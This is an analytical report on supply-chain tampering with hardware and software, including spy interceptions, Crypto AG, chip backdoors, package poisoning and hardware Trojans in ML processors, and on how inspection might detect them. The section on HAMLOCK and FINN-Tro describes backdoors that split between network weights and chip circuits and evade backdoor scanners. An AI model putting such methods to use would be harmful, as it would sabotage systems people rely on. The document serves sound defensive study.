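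The NSA has altered genuine products on their way to customers. An internal article, NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. One shipment was going to Syria's state telephone company. Several months later, an implant connected back to the NSA, which found it could also reach the country's mobile network and collect records of who called whom and from where. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported on such interceptions in December 2013, using leaked documents, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article itself in 2014.

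The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a 2019 review of leaked intelligence documents, describes similar operations. In one, the NSA intercepted phone equipment that its target had ordered from a manufacturer in China. In another, France's foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services and could read everything on them within about two years. The evidence for the French case is weaker because it comes from an American intelligence wiki that cites a source with only indirect access.

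The longest known operation began at the design stage. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold governments around the world machines whose encryption its owners could break, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. The case supports the concern that a government can tamper with products through a genuine manufacturer. But Crypto AG's customers bought from a neutral country, so a rule based on where equipment is made would not have protected them.

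Volkswagen's engine software is a confirmed example of hidden code with a trigger. It detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The Defense Science Board counts this as malicious insertion, although the company altered its own product, and did so for money. Researchers exposed the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software didn't detect a test.

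### The access route in a military-grade FPGA

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported what they believed was the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip, the ProASIC3, an FPGA from Actel, which Microsemi had since taken over. By analysing signals the chip gave off as it worked, they found an undocumented function and extracted the secret key that unlocked it. Anyone with the key could switch off the chip's security, read or replace its configuration, or permanently damage it. The function was part of the silicon, so no update could remove it.

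Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass a customer's security settings. It said it couldn't verify the findings because the researchers had not contacted it, according to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 fpga 'backdoor' claim*. The company said the function was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, and was disabled in every device it shipped. According to Evertiq, the researchers replied that customers had to program a special fuse to protect the function fully, and that the company didn't tell them this.

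Some media reports claimed that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor. Skorobogatov rejects this in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* and adds that Microsemi later confirmed the function was its factory test interface. But the researchers had contributed to the alarm with an earlier letter to government officials, which described an American military chip "manufactured in China", warned of huge consequences for national security and asked for more funding.

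The access route was therefore real, and the maker had designed it in. An attacker could exploit it, but nobody showed that the maker meant to harm its customers, so the case doesn't belong in a count of deliberate tampering.

### The disputed server boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server boards while they were being assembled in China for the American company Supermicro. The chips allegedly gave spies access to servers at about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources.

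Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards, including some of the types Bloomberg had mentioned, and the firm found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware", according to Fortune (2018). The audit is useful evidence, but Supermicro paid for it and didn't publish the report, and checking a sample of boards can't rule out a few altered ones elsewhere. US officials also rejected the story. Supermicro (2021) quotes the director of national intelligence as saying "we've seen no evidence" that anyone had manipulated its products.

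In 2021 Bloomberg published a longer account, which, according to DatacenterDynamics, alleged that the Pentagon had found servers sending network data to China in 2010, that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had opened an investigation in 2012. It still relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, asked why none of the alleged spy chips had turned up in public, and none appears to have done so since.

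Without an altered board or documents to support it, the story is poor evidence that such an attack took place, though security researchers generally accept that one is feasible. Anyone with an altered board could have settled the matter by letting independent engineers examine it. The denials were also unusually direct, although companies have commercial reasons to deny such a story and intelligence agencies may have reasons to keep it secret.

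### Radios that could be misused

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and found undocumented communication devices. It said they had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't establish how many products the experts had examined. Somebody presumably added the radios during board design or assembly. The report didn't show that anyone had used them for an attack.

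An undocumented radio can bypass the firewall that a power company relies on, so it is a serious security problem whatever its purpose. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a manufacturer fitting the same communications board to several models, or using the radio for remote maintenance and leaving it out of the manual. To show malice, investigators would need to find hidden commands, traffic that served no legitimate purpose, or evidence from the people who installed the radio.

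Later that year, the Oslo transport company Ruter tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong in an underground mine, where outside radio signals couldn't interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could reach the battery and power controls through a mobile connection used for updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus, though Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so. Many Western vehicles also accept remote updates, so this access illustrates a risk of depending on a manufacturer and is not evidence that Yutong intended to interfere.

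Governments have begun to act on such possibilities. When the FCC restricted foreign inverters and robots in July 2026, its fact sheet warned that foreign companies could turn off inverters, but it named no incident involving either product. The agency narrowed the inverter restrictions the following month (Casper, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, 2026). A September 2026 report on Chinese-made devices, from port cranes to buses, called for a common method of assessing the risks (IANS, *Chinese‑made devices pose growing security risks to Western infrastructure*, 2026). Such a method would be more useful if it recorded a device's capabilities separately from any known misuse of them.

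### No proven Trojan from a chip factory

In the confirmed hardware cases, attackers built the whole product, controlled its design or opened it in transit. Of the public cases, the FPGA comes closest to a chip with a hidden function, but its maker designed that function in. If the server board story were true, the attackers would have added a chip to the board rather than altered the circuits inside a processor.

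Governments may have wanted to go further. Heilman (2013) cites a leaked NSA budget request that listed a goal of "enabling" certain encryption chips by the end of 2013. Heilman takes this to mean building in a backdoor. The goal doesn't show whether the agency succeeded, or whether it planned to change the silicon, weaken the encryption method or get help from the manufacturer.

The Defense Science Board also saw incidents that may have been failed attempts to tamper with critical weapons systems. It gave no details and called evidence of successful tampering with parts in such systems "scarce". Its members had better access to military information than outside researchers do, so their finding is stronger evidence that successful tampering is rare than a lack of news stories would be. But the board finished collecting information in 2016, and it found that the Pentagon had made nobody responsible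 for gathering and analysing reports of supply-chain attacks.

### Attacks on software packages

Attackers tamper with software much more often than with hardware, sometimes including tools that developers of autonomous vehicles use. Ultralytics publishes a popular library for training neural networks to detect objects in images. In December 2024, an attacker submitted a proposed change whose branch name, normally just a label, contained commands that the project's automated build system ran. The official release process then published two versions containing a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The project removed them, but the attacker published two more a few days later.

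The attacker added the mining program after the code was written but before the package was published. A developer who reviewed the public source code would not have seen it, and a check of the package's publisher would have shown the real project. The attacker wanted money and probably had no interest in vehicles, but somebody with the same access could have stolen the keys a company uses to sign its vehicle software.

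In late 2022, somebody attacked PyTorch, which many companies use to build neural networks, by uploading a malicious package to the main public index of Python software. The package had the same name as a component of PyTorch's test releases, and the installation tool gave priority to the public index, so it downloaded the malicious version. According to Smith and Ingram, the package collected usernames, network addresses, files from the user's home directory, and environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

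Attackers have also hidden malware in trained models. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and others were still turning up a year later. The malware attacked the developer's computer, so these cases are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in the weights of a network that steers a vehicle.

Some recent attacks spread from one project to another. In September 2025, a self-copying program stole credentials from JavaScript developers and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. In March 2026, attackers compromised a security scanner used by LiteLLM, a Python library for connecting programs to language models, and then added code that steals credentials to two LiteLLM releases. Neither attack was aimed at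 vehicles, but ground stations, fleet websites and development tools often use the same kinds of packages.

In March 2024, an engineer investigating slow logins discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. The person who added it had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's volunteer maintainer. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not most of the stable versions that companies rely on.

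### What an attacker pays and gets

More cases of software tampering are on record, partly because software is easier to tamper with. An attacker can add malicious code to a software package with a home computer, public tools and one stolen password. To alter a chip, an attacker needs access to the design or the factory, must make the change work without breaking the chip, and may wait years for the chip to reach its target.

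| Method | What the attacker needs | Who receives the altered product | How the victim removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a software package | Sometimes one person and public tools | Anyone who installs that release | Delete it and replace any stolen keys |
| Intercepting a delivery | A trained team and access to shipments | The customer for that shipment | Replace the equipment |
| Building a whole product | Shell companies, a production site and years of work | Customers the attacker chooses | Stop using the product |
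| Altering a chip during design or fabrication | An insider or a cooperative manufacturer, and probably years of work | Potentially every buyer of that chip | Replace the chip |

Altering a chip appeals to an attacker because chips are hard to replace. An airline can reload software in an afternoon, but replacing processors across a fleet could take years. The Defense Science Board considered the commercial supply chain the easiest to get into, but thought an attacker would find it hard to predict which parts would reach a given weapon. It rated the supply of spare parts as the most attractive target for a sophisticated attacker, who can often learn from public repair contracts which part goes into which system.

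A chip designed for one model of flight controller is therefore a better target than a graphics processor that also goes into gaming computers and data centres. Both are harder to reach than the developer's build system. A company with a limited budget should protect that system first, because attackers have repeatedly broken into such systems.

### Rare, or hidden and kept for war

Some experts think few cases of hardware tampering are known because such attacks are rarely worthwhile. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that tampering during design or manufacture is highly risky and that attackers have many safer options. A 2007 NSA presentation supports this view. It describes supply-chain operations as a way into "isolated or complex networks", which ordinary hacking can't easily reach. The Defense Science Board pointed out that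 attackers can also use existing flaws.

Others suspect that the attacks exist but stay hidden. According to a secret US intelligence estimate from 2009, agencies lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain operations reliably, and victims and investigators were unwilling to report incidents. The security researcher Trammell Hudson, puzzled that so few firmware attacks had come to light, told The Intercept that either the industry was bad at detecting them or attackers saved them for carefully chosen targets.

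The walkie-talkies in Lebanon are the best evidence that an attacker may wait for a war. According to CBS News, Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of them, and they were not detonated for ten years. Anyone counting public cases of exploding communications equipment in 2023 would have missed them. A government that had put a Trojan in the processors of an enemy's drones would have the same reason to wait, because using it once would lead the enemy to search every other drone.

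The same operation also shows that attackers risk discovery if they wait. Mossad's director ordered the pager attack after hints that Hezbollah was becoming suspicious. Every altered device gives someone another chance to notice a strange battery or an unexplained signal. A Trojan in millions of commercial chips would have to go unnoticed by researchers, competitors and repair shops for years, although a few extra logic gates are much harder to spot than a sheet of explosive.

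The lack of discoveries is weak evidence that tampering is rare unless people are looking for it. Suppose a share f of chips contains a Trojan and an inspection finds it with probability d. Inspecting n chips should then reveal about n × f × d Trojans. If one chip in 1,000 has a Trojan and d is 5 percent, inspectors would have to examine 20,000 chips to expect to find one. This assumes the altered chips are spread evenly. If they all went to one air force, inspecting other customers' chips would reveal nothing.

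The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | If tampering is rare | If it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough inspection of parts in service | Undocumented test functions but almost no Trojans | Some Trojans, mostly in parts for particular customers |
| Company reports of suspicious parts | Most turn out to be design errors or counterfeits | Confirmed cases rise once reporting is compulsory |
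| Old intelligence files | Mostly intercepted deliveries and existing flaws | Successful changes to chips as well |
| Equipment failures in a war | Scattered, with ordinary causes | Many units with the same part fail together |

Both explanations could be partly true. Governments might alter very few chips but carefully choose ones that would matter a great deal in a war. The number of incidents would then be a poor measure of the danger, which would be lower for civil airlines than for air forces.

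### Evidence that would separate the two

Better reporting would be the cheapest first step toward measuring how often tampering happens. In 2017, the Pentagon's rules for reporting counterfeits didn't cover malicious code or hardware Trojans, and its rules for reporting cyber incidents exempted suppliers of off-the-shelf parts. The Defense Science Board wanted the shared database GIDEP to accept reports of software and firmware attacks as well. Those reports should state the production stage and whether investigators found evidence of intent, so that a test port left in by mistake doesn't count as sabotage. Laboratories should also report how many parts they examined without finding anything, because that number is needed to calculate the rate of tampering.

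Inspection would provide stronger evidence if laboratories chose the parts that an attacker would prefer to tamper with. They could take apart a random sample of spare processors for military aircraft, along with processors from vehicles that failed for no known reason. Random selection matters because a laboratory that examines only suspicious parts can't estimate how common tampering is. If careful inspections kept finding nothing, there would be much stronger evidence that tampering is rare, but only for the kinds of tampering that the inspectors had shown they could detect.

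Without exposing current operations, governments could publish the number of confirmed cases by decade and production stage, leaving out the names of suppliers and weapons. They could also declassify their own old operations. An agency knows whether it ever altered a chip in a factory, what that cost and whether the target noticed, even though it may not know what its enemies have hidden in its own equipment. These files would show whether an experienced attacker had found the method worthwhile, but files several decades old would describe much simpler chips than today's ML processors.

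## Whether a hidden change in an ML processor would be found

The lack of a proven Trojan from a chip factory is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. Researchers have hidden changes in ML hardware and searched chips for changes that others had hidden. In the laboratory, the attacks worked well. Several search methods also worked well there, but mostly for people who had the chip's design files, which buyers of commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) processors usually don't have.

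### Trojans that researchers have built

A backdoored neural network normally carries the whole attack in its weights, so carefully examining the network may reveal it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack between the network and the chip. The network is adjusted so that up to three neurons, the small units that make up the network, react unusually strongly to a certain pattern in the image. The network still gives the right answer on a clean chip, but on the altered chip one small circuit detects the strong reaction and another changes the answer.

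The tests used networks that recognise handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. With the added circuits, the networks gave the answer the attacker wanted for 93 to 100 percent of the images containing the pattern, compared with at most 0.6 percent without the circuits. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

Checks on the network alone found almost nothing. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which scan networks for backdoors, flagged none of the altered networks. IBD-PSC and TED, which examine how a network processes each image, caught 81 to 100 percent of the images that triggered a conventional backdoor but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. Retraining the network or pruning its little-used neurons didn't remove the attack either. Two tests that Amgain and colleagues ran on the inputs and outputs of the complete system, including the altered hardware,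 did little better than chance.

The evidence that the circuits themselves would go undetected is weaker. Amgain and colleagues didn't manufacture a chip or try any method of detecting hardware Trojans. They used design software to estimate that the circuits would add at most 0.1 percent to the chip's area, and argued that normal variation between chips would hide them. That is plausible for their largest design, where the circuits added about 0.01 percent to the chip's power use, but in the smallest they added 3.4 percent, which a laboratory might well notice.

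The attacker also needs control of both the network and the chip. A company that sells an accelerator and prepares the customer's network to run on it would have that control. The study leaves out general-purpose GPUs, so its findings apply more to custom accelerators than to the processor an avionics company would probably buy.

HAMLOCK does leave evidence, because the same network gives different outputs on altered and clean chips. An airline could record the images from each landing and later run them through the same network on another maker's processor. A large difference between the two processors' outputs would show that something had gone wrong. This would be too late to help the first aircraft, but it might be soon enough to protect the rest of the fleet.

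*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) demonstrates an attack on FINN, an open-source tool that generates FPGA designs from trained networks. The attack corrupts the tool and leaves the trained network unchanged. When the corrupted tool generates the circuit, it adds a counter to the network's last layer. After a set number of images, the circuit begins to change the scores from which the network chooses its answer.

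Ahmed and colleagues tested the result on a physical FPGA board. In the most damaging of six versions, accuracy fell from 92.96 to 10.12 percent on handwritten digits and from 84.19 to 10.00 percent on small photographs. Both tasks have ten possible answers, so the networks did about as well as guessing. The mildest version reduced accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points. The Trojan increased the use of the FPGA's basic logic blocks by up to 6.7 percent for the digit network and 2.5 percent for the larger photograph network. Power use changed by less than 10 milliwatts on boards that used roughly two watts, and speed hardly changed.

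FINN's simulation missed the Trojan because it checks a single image and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches its limit. Ahmed and colleagues tried no other detection method. In their experiment the counter reached its limit at the fifth image, so testing the finished board on a few hundred images would have revealed the most damaging version. But an attacker could choose a higher limit. At 30 images per second, a counter with a limit of one million would not reach it during a nine-hour bench test. A better check would be to generate the circuit again with a clean copy of FINN and compare the two designs.

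A Trojan in a vehicle could also distort a measurement instead of changing a label. Ahmed and colleagues describe an earlier attack, ShrinkBox, that alters the boxes a network draws around detected objects. A driving system that relies on those boxes then misjudges distances and may warn the driver late or not at all.

### How one bit can ruin a network

A harmful change can be much smaller than an added circuit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes an attack on an Nvidia workstation GPU using Rowhammer, a technique that accesses memory so intensively that nearby bits flip. A single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition networks by 56 to 80 percent.

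One bit can do so much damage because some of the bits in a stored weight set its scale. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest of these multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps the effect of the others.

In that 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other types of GPU, and they had turned off error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence, but it is no longer enough by itself. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced at least several hundred times as many flips on four Nvidia workstation GPUs. On one GPU with error correction turned on, they caused errors that it couldn't repair.

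A Rowhammer attacker runs a program on an unaltered GPU, so the attack isn't itself supply-chain tampering. But a malicious software package could give the attacker a way to run that program, and the experiments show how small a change can make a network fail. A separate chip in a landing computer could guard against such changes by regularly comparing a hash of the weights in memory with the approved value.

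### Testing and measuring a finished chip

A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs. It can reveal a Trojan only if one of the inputs sets off the trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a machine that tried a billion random numbers per second would need about 585 years, on average, to hit it.

Testers are more likely to find a Trojan if they try to cause events that rarely happen inside the chip, because a Trojan designer is likely to use a rare event as the trigger. Finding those events normally requires the design files, which buyers of COTS processors don't have. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) looked for a method these buyers could use. They identified rare events in an open-source processor and had a language model write programs to cause them. Then they ran the programs on two other open-source processors, treating those designs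 as unknown.

The programs caused more than 80 percent of the rarest events in each processor. On one processor, they were also tested against triggers that combine several events, and covered from about 60 to nearly 100 percent of them, depending on the part of the processor. This is promising for buyers without design files, but the results come from simulations, in which the researchers could see the internal signals. A buyer with a real chip would have to notice some outward effect, and a Trojan that copies a secret key may have none. The method also needs an open design with the same or a similar instruction set, and most ML processors have no close open equivalent.

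A laboratory can also measure power use and timing, since extra circuits draw current and can delay signals. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the smallest Trojans these measurements can typically detect are between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. The 1,341-gate Trojan that University of Illinois researchers demonstrated in 2007 made up about one part in 1,300 of its processor, so it might be detectable. In a processor with five billion gates, the same Trojan would be one part in 3.7 million, hundreds of times too small. Instruments and analysis may have improved since 2015, but they would have to improve a great deal to detect it.

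Power measurements also need a baseline, usually a chip known to be clean, which a COTS buyer doesn't have. Comparing many chips with each other can expose one that differs, but not a change that they all share. A chip designer could build in sensors to detect Trojans, but a dishonest foundry could alter the sensors too.

### Comparing the chip with its layout

Imaging doesn't require setting off the trigger, because an added circuit is visible even when inactive. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment on four generations of chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A red team made small changes to the design files after the chips had been manufactured. A blue team then compared the files with electron microscope images of the chips, without knowing what to look for. Altering the files instead of the chips created mismatches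 to find without the cost of making new chips.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, the standard building blocks that perform logical operations. The comparison also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

The Bochum researchers hoped that cleaner images and better software would solve the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a new method and found all the original changes. They also found that the red team could have chosen changes that were harder to detect. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells with different functions looked identical in the features the method compares. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. The 40- and 90-nanometre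 chips each had one such pair.

Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of an open-source processor. The change made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, which would defeat the separation between trusted and untrusted software. They didn't manufacture the chip, but the available images suggest that an inspector wouldn't have seen the difference.

A chip designer can prevent this with little effect on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to avoid the nine cell types that made up the five look-alike pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013 percent, and the effects on speed and power were similarly tiny. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

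Imaging at this resolution normally destroys the chip and requires expensive equipment and many hours of work. X-rays can leave the chip intact, but sharp enough images have so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Ordinary electron microscope images can also miss changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, which alter how a transistor behaves without changing its shape.

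Destroying a few chips to inspect them is acceptable if the attacker altered the masks, because every chip made from those masks has the same change and one specimen can represent the rest. If somebody swapped a few chips during packaging, the laboratory faces the same sampling problem as with counterfeits, since the chips it inspects may not include the swapped ones.

Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as chip features shrink. No public results of this kind appear to exist for chips below 28 nanometres, and the leading ML processors have much smaller features.

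### Searching the design files

Imaging can't find a Trojan that was already in the layout, because the chip will match its design files. Somebody has to search those files for it, which is especially important if the panel that reviewed the Pentagon's approach in 2023 was right that tampering is more likely during design than during fabrication.

In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise wires that belong to Trojans. They tested it on 16 small benchmark circuits, each time training it on circuits from other families. On average, it flagged 98.47 percent of the Trojan wires and cleared 98.14 percent of the others.

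These percentages are of wires, not chips. A clean design with 10,000 wires would have about 186 false alarms, so a flagged wire is only a reason to look more closely. The result also depended on how much of the surrounding circuit the software considered. It found only 70 percent of the Trojan wires when it considered less, and 91 percent when it considered more. An engineer searching an unfamiliar design wouldn't know which setting was best.

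Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, worked with much larger designs and used no examples of known Trojans. Their software learns which connections are common in a design, then ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. The top 10 percent of the list contained 60 percent of the Trojan gates on average across all the designs, and 90 percent in the larger ones.

The largest design had 9.87 million gates, of which 171 belonged to Trojans. The top tenth of the list included 154 of these among more than 980,000 other gates, or about one Trojan gate in every 6,400. No engineer could examine them all by hand, so the list is mainly useful for deciding where to run slower, more precise checks. Real chips also contain testing and power-saving circuits that look unusual for legitimate reasons. Some of the benchmarks had no testing circuits, so the results are probably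 better than they would be in practice.

### Who has what each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Who usually has it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | The chip and the expected outputs | Any buyer | Triggers that the test doesn't set off |
| Power and timing measurement | A clean chip for comparison and suitable tests | Chip maker, or buyer of a custom chip | Changes that are tiny compared with the chip |
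| Imaging | The layout, chips to destroy and an electron microscope | Chip designer with a specialist laboratory | Look-alike cells, chemical changes and Trojans already in the layout |
| Design file search | A list of the gates and their connections | Chip designer, or buyer of a custom chip | Changes made after the search |

Unless the chip maker cooperates, the company building the camera-guided landing computer can run only functional tests on its commercial off-the-shelf processor. It can search the files for the logic it puts on its FPGA, but it doesn't have the files for the FPGA's silicon. The National Academies found that buyers also rarely have the equipment to detect malicious circuits, and often lack the training to use it.

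A buyer can ask the chip maker to run the searches and share the results. This would help against a dishonest engineer or a corrupted design block, but not if the chip maker itself was part of the attack.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when altered chips are very rare. Suppose that one chip in a million is altered, and that a test detects 95 percent of altered chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. A laboratory that tests a million chips can expect to catch 0.95 altered chips and flag about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one in 10,500 flagged chips is altered.

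In general, if p is the share of altered chips, d is the chance of detecting one and f is the chance of flagging a clean one, the probability that an alarm is right is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Improving d barely helps here, because even if the test caught every altered chip, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be correct. Reducing f helps much more: if the test wrongly flagged only one clean chip in a million, almost half of its alarms would be correct.

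A laboratory can also repeat the examination with different methods. The table shows the probability that a chip flagged by one, two or three tests has been altered, assuming that the tests have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Share of chips altered | One alarm | Two alarms | Three alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% | 99% |
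| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Real tests often aren't independent. An undocumented testing circuit might cause a false alarm in every test, so three alarms could be little more evidence of tampering than one. Requiring all three alarms before flagging a chip also means missing more altered chips. If each test detects 95 percent of altered chips, and the tests are independent, only 86 percent of altered chips will set off all three.

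The table also shows how much the chance that an alarm is correct depends on the rate of tampering, which nobody knows. An alarm about a likely target, such as a processor made for one air force, deserves more attention than the same alarm about a gaming processor.

False alarms are a bigger problem for an investigator than for a buyer. An investigator who wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage needs to know that the alarm is right. A buyer with 1,000 chips can set aside the ten or so that fail the test without finding out why they failed, if it can do without them. This works only when the false alarms are scattered among the chips. If a harmless feature of the design causes them, every chip will fail.

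### From test chips to commercial processors

No published experiment has measured how often inspectors would find a Trojan in a commercial ML processor. Extrapolating from the smaller chips is risky, partly because the number of false alarms grows with the size of the design. At the rate in the Bochum experiment, a processor with five billion cells would produce about 1.7 million false alarms. A laboratory would also have to repeat the imaging for each type of die in the package.

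The attacks in these experiments were also fairly easy to detect. Researchers tested SALTY on public benchmark Trojans, and the Bochum red team didn't use the most deceptive cells. A real attacker could test a Trojan against the published detectors before using it. Detection rates would therefore probably be lower against an attacker who prepares carefully.

The size of an ML processor may help the defender in one way. Popryho and colleagues found that their ranking worked slightly better on their two largest designs, which they attribute to the greater repetition in larger circuits. ML processors contain thousands of copies of the same arithmetic units, so a gate that doesn't fit the pattern might stand out. But only the chip maker and its partners could carry out that search.

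The designer of a custom chip at 28 nanometres or larger would have a good chance of catching the kinds of changes tested so far by avoiding look-alike cells, searching the design files and imaging some finished chips. The buyer of a COTS ML processor can do little more than run functional tests, which would probably miss a change that only a rare trigger activates. The case for controlling where chips come from assumes that inspection would usually miss an altered chip. That assumption looks reasonable for COTS ML processors, but much weaker for a custom chip whose buyer has the design files.

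### Machine-checked proofs of software

A hidden change is easier to find in software, because a company can often read the code that it runs. As well as testing a program, engineers can write a mathematical proof that it has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so the proof's author doesn't have to be honest or competent.

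Such proofs have often taken years of expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. AI models have begun to write such proofs, which could greatly reduce the work required.

If proofs cost less to produce, it would be realistic to use them for much more of a vehicle's software. The avionics company could start with the code that reads camera data, checks update signatures and monitors the landing computer's output. Attackers commonly take control by exploiting memory errors in such code, and a proof can rule out these errors for the cases it covers. The company could also require a new proof with every update.

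A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A backdoor can be free of memory errors, so a proof of memory safety does not rule one out. To do that, engineers would have to specify how the program should behave, for example that it never accepts an update without a valid signature. The company must also make sure that the aircraft runs the program the proof describes, which an independent rebuild can help confirm.

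Proofs are less useful for the neural network's judgement, because there is no complete specification to prove it against. They also hold only if the processor carries out its instructions correctly. On the altered processor that Dorschel and colleagues designed, another program could take control from proven software, because the chip wouldn't enforce the barrier between them.

The same approach might help with some hardware. Popryho and colleagues point out that formal verification can exclude a Trojan only if the specification captures everything the circuit may do, which is rarely possible for a whole processor. A circuit generated from a trained network is an easier case, because the network specifies the right output for each image. Trying to prove that the circuit always computes the same result as the network, however many images it has already processed, would expose FINN-Tro's counter.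 The company would need the generated design files, so it could do this for its own FPGA but not for a COTS processor.

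## How dependent autonomous systems are on foreign processors, and what leaving would cost

Vehicle makers can run into trouble if their supply of processors is cut off, even if the processors contain no hidden circuits. They therefore also have to consider the risks of depending on foreign processors and the cost of ending that dependence.

American and European makers depend on China mainly for motors, batteries, sensors and circuit boards, but they depend on Taiwan and South Korea for advanced processors. China's government could refuse export licences to particular customers. The bigger dangers in Taiwan are an earthquake or a war, either of which could stop production for every customer. Import bans on Chinese parts don't protect against either.

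### Who designs the processors and who makes them

The table lists some common processors for navigation and perception. A second source is another supplier of a part that fits the same board and runs the same software. Dates refer to the product launch, company statement or report behind each entry. Chip makers often don't say which factory makes a chip, so the foundries in the Nvidia and Qualcomm rows come from trade reports.

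| Processor | Used in | Designer | Foundry and its home country | Second source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin | Drones, robots | Nvidia, US | Samsung, South Korea | None known | 2022 |
| Jetson Thor | Robots | Nvidia, US | TSMC, Taiwan | None known | August 2025 |
| DRIVE AGX Thor | Cars | Nvidia, US | TSMC, Taiwan | None known | December 2025 |
| QRB5165 | Drones | Qualcomm, US | TSMC, Taiwan | None known | 2021 |
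| EyeQ5, EyeQ6 | Cars | Mobileye, Israel | TSMC, Taiwan | None known | December 2025 |
| AI5 | Cars | Tesla, US | Samsung, South Korea, and TSMC, Taiwan | Two foundries planned | October 2025 |
| Journey series | Cars | Horizon Robotics, China | TSMC, Taiwan | None known | October 2024 |
| Zynq UltraScale+ (FPGA with processors) | Aircraft, drones | AMD, US | TSMC, Taiwan | None known | 2015 |

TSMC and Samsung also run factories in the US, but Nvidia's supply chain is still mainly in Asia, according to PolicyRisk's summary of Nvidia's annual filing. Most drone makers share that exposure, because Nvidia and Qualcomm make the chipsets in most drone computers, according to War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026), a survey of American suppliers.

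A car maker can be several suppliers removed from the foundry that makes its chips. Mobileye buys all its EyeQ driver-assistance chips from STMicroelectronics, which relies on TSMC to make the EyeQ5 and EyeQ6. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye warned that moving to another supplier would take a long time and probably leave it short of chips. Its contract with STMicroelectronics doesn't guarantee long-term prices or quantities, and either side can end the arrangement at any time. In 2021 and 2022, STMicroelectronics couldn't meet Mobileye's demand, and Mobileye had to run down its chip inventory.

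Chinese cars depend on Taiwan too. Horizon Robotics has shipped more than 10 million Journey processors and supplies 27 car makers, including China's ten largest. It is one of TSMC's major customers, DIGITIMES reported in October 2024. A blockade of Taiwan would also hurt Chinese car makers, which gives Beijing one reason to avoid it. Despite Taiwan's chip factories, its own drone makers still rely on foreign chips, according to Liao and Wang (2026) in *Taiwan drones still rely on foreign chips despite shift away from China*.

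Tesla is the exception in the table. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in October 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make its next driving chip, the AI5. He later said the two versions would differ slightly because each foundry converts a design into a physical layout differently, but that Tesla wanted the same software to run on both. Tesla can arrange this because it owns the design and expects to buy many chips. A company that buys a few hundred Jetson modules can't have a second foundry make them.

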